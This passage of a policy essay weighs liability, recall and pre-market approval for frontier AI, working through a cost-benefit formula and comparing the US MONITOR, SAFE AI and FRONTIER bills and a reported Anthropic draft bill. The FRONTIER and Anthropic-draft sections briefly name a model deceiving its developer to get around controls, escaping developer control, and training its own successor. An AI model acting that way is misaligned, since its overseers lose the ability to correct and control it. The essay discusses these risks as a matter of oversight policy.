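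Under liability, a firm pays for as long as its bad product stays on the market. If the firm captured the whole benefit of a good product, charging it for the whole harm of a bad one would lead it to the right decision at every stage. If it captures only part of the benefit, full liability makes it give up on promising products too early and withdraw others too soon, so the best charge is lower than the harm. Even with that charge, the firm abandons some products too early and releases others with too little testing, because learning whether a product is good is worth less to the firm than to society.

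Under withdrawal orders, the regulator removes the product once the evidence becomes bad enough. The firm pays no damages, so a successful launch is worth more to it, and it persists with testing for longer than it would under liability with the same withdrawal threshold. It may release the product sooner, because it earns money even if the product is bad. But it also has a reason to wait, because if the evidence is strong at launch, it will take longer to fall to the withdrawal threshold.

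Under approval, the regulator controls both release and withdrawal, but the firm decides how long to keep paying for tests. If the benefit that the firm doesn't capture is small, the firm tests for too long, hoping that a poor product will test well by luck. If that benefit is large, the firm gives up too early.

A regulator with all three tools should combine them like this:

| Uncaptured benefit of a good product | Best combination |
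|---|---|
| None | Liability for the full harm is enough |
| Small | Approval and withdrawal at the ideal thresholds, with some liability to discourage excessive testing |
| Large | Approval and withdrawal at lower thresholds than the ideal, with no liability |

If the regulator must choose between liability and approval, liability is better when the uncaptured benefit is small and approval is better when it is large. Henry and colleagues argue that real regulation roughly follows this pattern. Most ordinary products need no approval, and courts deal with any harm. Drugs, which can greatly benefit public health, go through long trials but rarely lead to liability unless the company withheld information. Aircraft fall in between, with lenient approval. An official audit they cite found that one manufacturer approved 90 percent of the design decisions for its own aircraft. The Boeing 737 MAX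 went from first flight to certification in 394 days. The pattern shows that the model is realistic, but two 737 MAX aircraft later crashed, so it doesn't show that the leniency was wise.

### What the model implies for frontier AI

Frontier AI probably has large benefits that developers don't capture, especially if competition keeps prices low. The model therefore implies that approval is better than liability, but that the threshold for approval should be fairly low. I put more weight on the first conclusion than on the second. The argument for a low threshold is that a strict one would make firms give up on testing good products. Developers that already spend heavily on frontier models seem unlikely to give up because the examination is somewhat harder, though a small newcomer might.

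The harm in the main model also builds up steadily and stops when the product is withdrawn. This fits a drug with a common side effect better than an AI model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Henry and colleagues note that if the harm comes as a single event, a payment afterwards would not lead the firm to withdraw the product, so the regulator would have to order the withdrawal. That order would come too late to prevent the damage from that event, which strengthens the case for reviewing products before release.

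They also assume that firms can't hide test results and that the regulator is competent and serves the public. Volkswagen violated the first assumption, and the air bag screeners at NHTSA lacked necessary training. The paper itself warns that specialised regulators need expertise that is hard to build in a fast-moving industry, and that the industry can capture them.

Approval also raises the question of whether victims can still sue. The US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Wyeth v. Levine* that FDA approval does not protect drug makers from lawsuits under state law, but 8–1 in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that it does protect makers of medical devices. In the Henry model, this protection makes sense only if the uncaptured benefit is large. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) also supports it in some cases, because courts make mistakes and fear of an unpredictable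 verdict can stop firms from doing something useful. For frontier AI, one reason to keep liability is that current tests are weak. An approval based on them would be a poor substitute for the judgment of a court that has seen the harm.

### A worked example

The following formula gives a rough test of whether an approval requirement, or gate, is worth having when the alternative is release followed by recall:

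net gain = *p* × *s* × (1 − *r*) × *H* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B* − *D*

- *p* is the chance that a new model is dangerous.
- *s* is the chance that the examiner's tests catch a dangerous model.
- *r* is the share of the harm that a recall would prevent.
- *H* is the harm a dangerous model would do if nobody stopped it.
- *f* is the chance that the examiner refuses a safe model.
- *B* is the cost of such a false refusal.
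- *D* is the cost of delaying every model for the examination.

The benefit of pre-market approval includes only the harm it prevents that a recall would not. Suppose, hypothetically, that *p* is 2 percent, *f* is 10 percent, and *H*, *B* and *D* are 100, 5 and 0.3 in the same unit of money, such as billions of dollars. False refusals then cost an average of 0.49 per model, and delay brings the total to 0.79.

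| Share of harm a recall prevents | Chance that tests catch the danger | Harm the gate prevents | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 0.10 | −0.69 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.90 | +0.11 |
| 10% | 30% | 0.54 | −0.25 |

If a recall would prevent 90 percent of the harm, the loss from the gate's delay far outweighs the harm the gate prevents. The gate would break even only if the harm were 790 rather than 100. If a recall would prevent only 10 percent, because somebody has copied the weights or the damage happens in a few hours, the same gate is worthwhile. Even then, it isn't worthwhile if the tests catch 30 percent of dangerous models instead of 50. Frontier AI combines irreversible harm, which favors a gate, with weak tests, which count against one, so people who agree about the danger can still disagree about approval.

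Better tests would help, but they may take longer. In the example with 10 percent recall, raising the catch rate from 30 to 50 percent prevents another 0.36 of harm per model. Longer testing is therefore worthwhile only if the extra delay causes a smaller loss than that.

The formula leaves out deterrence. Developers who expect an examination may build safer models, just as carmakers strengthen their cars to pass crash tests. If approval halved the share of dangerous models to 1 percent, its net gain in the second row would rise from 0.11 to about 0.55. Approval would still produce a net loss in the first row, because recall was already preventing most of the harm.

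It also ignores what happens after a refusal. Approval is more useful if the developer fixes the model and resubmits it, and less useful if customers turn to an unapproved model from abroad. Approval can also make users careless about risks the tests missed. Recalls can do harm too, such as when they remove safe products from the market. The examiner can learn from each case, so an approval requirement that loses money in its first year may be worth keeping.

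The formula's most difficult omission is a harm too large to estimate. If *H* is a million and a recall would prevent none of it, even a test that catches one dangerous model in a thousand prevents an expected harm of 20, far more than the loss from the gate's delay. The formula then favors almost any gate, however bad its tests, and no longer helps to choose between them. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, warn against this kind of reasoning. They argue that someone can always imagine the end of the world, but that this alone does not justify the most restrictive response, and that regulators should also consider how people would react to the danger.

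### Who has to prove what?

The same tests can produce very different results depending on who benefits from the doubt. Suppose an examination can end in three ways:

| Result of the examination | Dangerous models | Safe models |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to be dangerous | 50% | 10% |
| Unclear | 40% | 40% |
| Apparently shown to be safe | 10% | 50% |

If the authority must show that a model is dangerous before refusing it, it approves the unclear cases. It then refuses half of the dangerous models and a tenth of the safe ones, as in the example above with a net gain of 0.11.

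If the developer must show that its model is safe, the authority also refuses unclear cases, including those in which the model is safe. With the same models and tests, it now catches 90 percent of the dangerous models but refuses half of the safe ones. If the other numbers stay the same, the gate prevents 1.62 of harm per model, but false refusals subtract 2.45 and delay subtracts another 0.3, leaving a net loss of 1.13.

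The stricter rule is better once *H* exceeds about 272. So the burden of proof should vary with how bad the possible harm is. Regulators can reasonably demand positive evidence that a model won't help build a biological weapon, but not that it will never give bad investment advice.

Inconclusive results are a particular concern for AI, because tests can rarely rule out a dangerous ability and a large share of examinations may therefore be inconclusive. If a government promises to approve only models that developers have proved safe, it may end up banning nearly all of them, or its examiners may quietly accept weaker proof.

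### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Carpenter and Ezell asked whether AI could have something like the FDA's system for new drugs. They define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto, where the regulator uses the test data to decide whether a product can be released. The veto makes the testing rules easier to enforce, because a firm that ignores them gets no approval. It also gives firms a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, since their future profits depend on products it has yet to approve. The same would apply to AI developers, which depend on a steady stream of new models.

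This system works for drugs under conditions that frontier AI meets only partly:

| What drug regulators can rely on | How frontier AI differs |
|---|---|
| The product is a specific molecule | Further training or new tools can change a model's risks, so it is unclear when it becomes a new product |
| The sponsor of each drug is well known | Other companies adapt and deploy models, often without the developer's knowledge of how they work |
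| Doctors know many of the likely harms, such as liver damage | Some harms have never happened, and perhaps nobody has imagined them |
| The regulator knows when a firm runs a trial | A developer can test privately and may not document the results |
| An unapproved drug is hard to sell through doctors and insurers | A small laboratory or a foreign developer could release a model outside the system |

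Drug trials also produce data that regulators can pool. Thousands of patients take the same molecule, so a statistician can estimate how often it damages the liver. A modified AI model may behave differently from the original, so experience with one may be a poor guide to the other. Attacking a model to find its weaknesses is more like a bank stress test, in which regulators ask how a bank would cope with an imagined crisis. Carpenter and Ezell point out that stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

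A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused, but an AI model can be dangerous even if it never goes on sale, because someone can steal its weights. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether large training runs or data centres should need approval as well.

Enforcement is difficult even in established industries. Makers of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008 promised 85 follow-up studies. Five years later they had completed only 26, and another 8 were awaiting the agency's review. American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. No AI regulator has nearly that many, though one would have far fewer firms to watch.

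Carpenter and Ezell consider the greatest obstacles to approval to be enforcement and the lack of well-established indicators of catastrophic risk. They noted that training a frontier model takes so much computing power that a government can hope to detect it. Enforcement has become easier since they wrote, because the European Union now requires developers to report models that pass its computing threshold. Well-established indicators are still lacking. AISI's simulated networks come closest to a standard measure for one danger, that of a model breaking into computer systems. Approval would therefore fit that risk better than a vaguer one, such as a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

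Reporting duties and voluntary tests could prepare the way for AI approval by showing which risks regulators can measure and which tests predict trouble. American drug regulation developed in a similar way. When it began in 1906, regulators could inspect drugs and remove them from the market, but could not block new ones. They began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s, after advances in pharmacology and several crises, and from 1962 manufacturers had to prove that their drugs worked. Countries that regulate early also need not lose out to laxer ones. Europe once had weaker drug rules than the United States, but it moved towards the American standard.

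But the drug system took most of a century to develop, and Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that learning by experience has a serious drawback for frontier AI because the most severe harms could create conditions that are hard to escape.

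## What would a workable regime for frontier AI look like?

Early proposals for regulating frontier models tended to favour licensing. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues presented licences as the strictest of their options, and CSIS notes that OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models that year. In 2024 Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* proposed two approval gates, one before a large training run and one before deployment.

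A review before training would have to work differently from a review before deployment. Before training, there is no model to test, so an examiner can only judge the developer by how well it guards its weights, what it plans to build and how its earlier models behaved. Before deployment, the examiner can test the model, but by then the developer has paid for the training, and its staff may have been using the model for weeks.

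*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three detailed bills that members of Congress had produced by December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block a dangerous one.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Sen. Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Rep. Maloy (Republican) | Rep. Trahan (Democrat), at first with Rep. Obernolte (Republican) |
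| Does a release need permission? | Yes | No, but the model must meet federal safety standards | No |
| Who does the examining? | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| How can the government stop a model? | By withholding approval | The Commerce Secretary can block one that seems unacceptably dangerous | The Commerce Secretary can suspend one that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |

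SAFE AI is still a discussion draft, which its sponsors released on 2 December. Schiff introduced MONITOR the next day, according to Targeted News Service. FRONTIER dates from July, and Trahan revised it in November.

### Inside the FRONTIER Act

The July version of FRONTIER answers most of the questions that the car regimes raise. It covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and divides their developers into three tiers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*:

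- Every developer of such a model must report critical safety incidents. It must also publish a report on the model's abilities and risks by the time it deploys the model.
- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and undergo an independent audit every year.
- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the Commerce Department licenses.

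The revenue tests leave a gap because a company could spend $20 billion on a model, sell nothing and stay in the lowest tier. If it only used the model internally, it would have no deployment to report on. The new regulator could raise the thresholds by rule, but the summary describes no power to lower them. The European Commission, by contrast, can add models to its list.

An IVO mainly judges the developer. It has access to unredacted records and continuously assesses whether the company's framework, governance and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. European authorities similarly check a carmaker's production arrangements, but they also test a car.

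The bill sets a very loose standard, defining the acceptable level as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a verifier compared averages, a model worth $50 billion to society would pass despite a 4 percent chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, because 4 percent of a trillion is $40 billion. Nobody can yet measure such a probability well enough to tell 4 percent from 6. American carmakers certify against standards that the law requires to be objective, but FRONTIER sets no comparable standards for its verifiers.

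The reporting rules are better than those for cars. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a close reading of the bill, points out that three of the four kinds of critical safety incident don't require any harm. The developer must report stolen weights, loss of control over a model, or a model that deceives the developer to get around controls. NHTSA mostly learns of a defect once cars have started to fail.

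The bill would require a developer to publish a new report when it substantially modifies a model, but it leaves the definition of "substantially" to the regulator, which would have 180 days to write one. A definition based on further training would not cover changes such as adding new tools or weakening a classifier.

### A recall power with an appeal

FRONTIER would give the Secretary of Commerce a recall-like power that also covers a model's development and internal use. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The order expires after 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding.

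The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to the federal courts in Washington, D.C. The fine for defying an order is up to $10 million per violation per day. At the maximum rate, the fine for a single violation would pass the $105 million limit for car recalls on the eleventh day.

Under FRONTIER, the Commerce Department's order in the June dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 would have had to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. Six days after the order, four members of Congress, including Obernolte, asked the department about its legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). In August, the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from the Office of Sen. Gillibrand also asked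 which officials decide.

Anthropic would also have had a good argument at the hearing. Under the bill, a model's help in building a cyber weapon counts only if it is "not otherwise publicly available", and Anthropic had found that other models could produce the same exploit demonstration. The government could still have argued that a better version of the bypass would unlock much more, but it would have needed evidence that this was about to happen.

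The bill makes these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That only partly closes the route the Commerce Department took in June, because an administration could still use export controls and give another reason, such as foreign espionage.

A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. A working switch would be useful under any regime, but someone would still have to know when to use it, and it would not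 stop copies running on other people's computers.

### Government examiners or private ones?

FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on private verifiers, while SAFE AI would place government staff inside the companies. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers licensed verifiers because they can adjust as models and best practices change, whereas technical standards written into law cannot. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, gives a reason for not simply paying the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to run the tests: "the tests don't exist yet."

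That is a good argument for funding new tests but a weaker one for using private examiners. Without a reliable test, a private examiner can't examine a model any better than an official can, and it has more reason to pass a client's model. The British government's AI Security Institute built some of the hardest cyber tests now in use.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues for government examiners on practical grounds. There are only about five frontier developers, so a government team could be faster and more independent than a private examination industry that has to start from nothing.

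The number of examiners needed seems manageable. METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, or 27.5 person-weeks. If five developers each released four models a year, examining every model at that depth would take 550 person-weeks, or about a dozen full-time examiners. METR looked mainly at one question, so examining all the models fully might take 50 or 100 people. Hiring them would be the harder part, because the developers want the same experts and can pay them more.

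Under FRONTIER, the developer hires its own verifier, much as European carmakers choose and pay their technical services. The new regulator would write rules on conflicts of interest and on when a verifier loses its licence, and Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent of the AI industry. But with perhaps five clients in the market, losing one could ruin a verifier, which gives it a reason to be lenient in ways that wouldn't put its licence at risk.

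European car regulation suggests some repairs:

- The regulator could assign the verifier and collect the fee from the developer.
- A developer could have to disclose every verifier that had refused to pass it, as a carmaker must declare that no other authority has refused its design.
- A different examiner could retest the model after release, as in the European Commission's own tests of approved cars.

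SAFE AI's evaluators would not depend on a developer for their income. They would test models before both internal and external deployment, including models that never go on sale. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff could also watch how a model behaves in ordinary use, when there are fewer signs of a test. But they might adopt the company's views or hope for a job there, so a regulator would need to rotate them and restrict where they can work next.

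Somebody has to read the test results, whoever does the testing. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July bill establishes its regulator in a single line of the definitions, which has the Secretary appoint the official in charge. That office would have 180 days to write the rules for frameworks, verifiers and modifications. Without enough skilled staff, it could overlook warnings, as NHTSA did.

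### Permission, or a power to object?

MONITOR is the closest of the three to European type approval, because a developer must wait for permission. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. It would also give the regulator the kind of leverage that made Volkswagen confess.

Approval also lets officials hurt a company by doing nothing. Under a licensing law, a hostile official could leave an application undecided, whereas under FRONTIER the same official has to issue an order, give reasons and defend them at a hearing. Londoño, the Cato Institute critic, worries about this kind of private pressure.

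A deadline would limit such delays but weaken the review. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before release but would not let it block any. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release. The institute concluded that such a requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that the agency had the staff and tools to keep up. A developer could submit three models at once and release two of them unevaluated after the deadline passed.

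A possible compromise is to let the model go on sale when the deadline passes unless the regulator gives written reasons for an extension. The developer could challenge those reasons in court within days. Regulators could also refuse approval outright only for the few risks they can test, such as breaking into computer networks, and require safeguards and monitoring for vaguer risks.

SAFE AI goes furthest in regulating the speed of AI progress. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), CAISI could require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. In effect, it could forbid companies from fully automating AI research. The revised FRONTIER bill also adds a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that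 trains a more powerful successor by itself (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

A limit on how fast capabilities grow would be very hard to enforce. METR could not tell whether Anthropic's models were improving at more or less than twice their earlier pace, and a regulator would have the same difficulty. Limits on inputs such as computing power are easier to check, since an inspector can count chips and read electricity meters, but they would become less effective as developers learned to do more with the same hardware.

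SAFE AI would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This fits the economic argument for combining regulation with liability. A hacked company could seek damages without waiting for an overworked regulator to notice its case, and a developer that had passed its evaluation would still have a reason to be careful.

### What the developers ask for

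Anthropic has written its own bill. Politico obtained the confidential draft in October, and an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

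Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine developers and their models. If they found such a risk, they would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the result.

Much of this, including the thresholds and the 72 hours, resembles the July version of FRONTIER. Anthropic says it has advocated these proposals to lawmakers since June, so the resemblance may partly reflect its lobbying. Both may also have borrowed from California's law.

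Anthropic has an interest in keeping the government's power to block models narrow, having lost two of its own for almost three weeks. In November it sold shares to the public at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, and an unexpected shutdown could now cost its shareholders a great deal. That interest doesn't make the proposal wrong, because a clear limit on that power would also protect Anthropic's competitors and customers, and the company is asking for compulsory evaluations that would apply to its own models.

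Two details favour developers more than they need to. Paying evaluators the same fee for a good or bad result does not remove the conflict of interest, because an evaluator also wants next year's contract. A deadline that runs from the end of the assessment gives the evaluator a reason to prolong it, and the five-day rule for American carmakers has the same flaw. A better rule would count from when the evaluator first sees credible evidence of a serious danger.

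In early December 2026, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". Established developers can afford compliance more easily than newcomers, so support for regulation can serve their commercial interests even when it is sincere.

Developers also have an interest in whether states or the federal government write the rules. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws, and the July version of FRONTIER would have barred states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits or incident reports. The revised version only sets a federal minimum, and Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws. California proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in November, so developers could face stricter rules there than under federal law.

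### Objections and replies

Supporters of compulsory review point out that the present tests are voluntary. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, calls independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and argues that only a law can make every company accept them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants outside reviewers to confirm that the standards work, that particular systems are safe, and that developers' general practices are sound. It also wants a fair and clear procedure for restricting or pausing a model.

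Review would delay useful models along with dangerous ones. Tesla's European application took about 18 months, but much of that time went on technology that no ordinary rule covered, and OpenAI's informal wait in the summer lasted only twelve days. If examiners start work while a model is still in internal use, as SAFE AI proposes, they can finish much of the review before the developer is ready to sell.

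Requiring an examination could favour incumbents, because the expense could ruin a small company when a large one could easily afford it. FRONTIER addresses this by requiring a verifier only for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue. That may be too generous to newcomers, since a small company can build a dangerous model if an investor pays for the computers. Thresholds based on a model's capabilities would make more sense than thresholds based on its developer's revenue, but they would require at least a short test of every model near the frontier.

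If nobody knows what a safe model looks like, an approval may only give false reassurance. The best response is to start with what examiners can already measure and to publish each test's limits with its result. A certificate could state that a model's safeguards resisted expert attack for a given number of hours, without calling the model safe. An AI regulator could also treat its first standards as temporary, like Europe's exemptions for new car technology, which expire or lead to new rules.

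**Foreign and open-weight models.** The hardest objection to answer is that an American developer might wait for approval while a Chinese competitor publishes a similar model for anyone to download. FRONTIER's definition includes any developer in interstate or foreign commerce, but an American order would have little effect on a company with no American business to lose. The emergency power applies to a developer's own conduct, so it would apparently not let the Secretary order a hosting company to stop running somebody else's model. Congress could add that power fairly easily, though it would not cover privately held copies.

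The same objection applies to recalls, and more strongly for open-weight models, because a country can at least examine its own developers' models before they publish them. Domestic review also gives a government something to offer in negotiations with other countries. The United Nations car rules grew out of countries accepting each other's approvals, and a country without its own approval system would have nothing to exchange.

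### What could pass, and when it would start

None of the three bills is close to becoming law. SAFE AI is the only one with formal support from both parties. The July version of FRONTIER, H.R. 9925, went to two House committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*) and lapses if it has not passed when the new Congress begins in January. In September, negotiators in the Senate were working on a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let Washington block unsafe models and override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In October, a bill that Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were reportedly preparing still looked far from a deal (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*).

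Democrats won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will have 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate. Most bills there need 60 votes, however, and President Trump can veto whatever passes. His June order explicitly rejected compulsory licensing. A bill that gives the government a power to object may therefore have a better chance than one that requires permission. The sponsors of SAFE AI present it in roughly those terms. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs speaks of "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models".

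Timing is the main weakness of SAFE AI. The Secretary would receive the emergency power almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. That is a long time in AI development, since OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5 eighteen months before December 2026. If Congress passed the bill in spring 2027, the full system would start in autumn 2028. Until then, the Secretary could halt a model but would still depend on voluntary tests and developers' own reports to decide which one.
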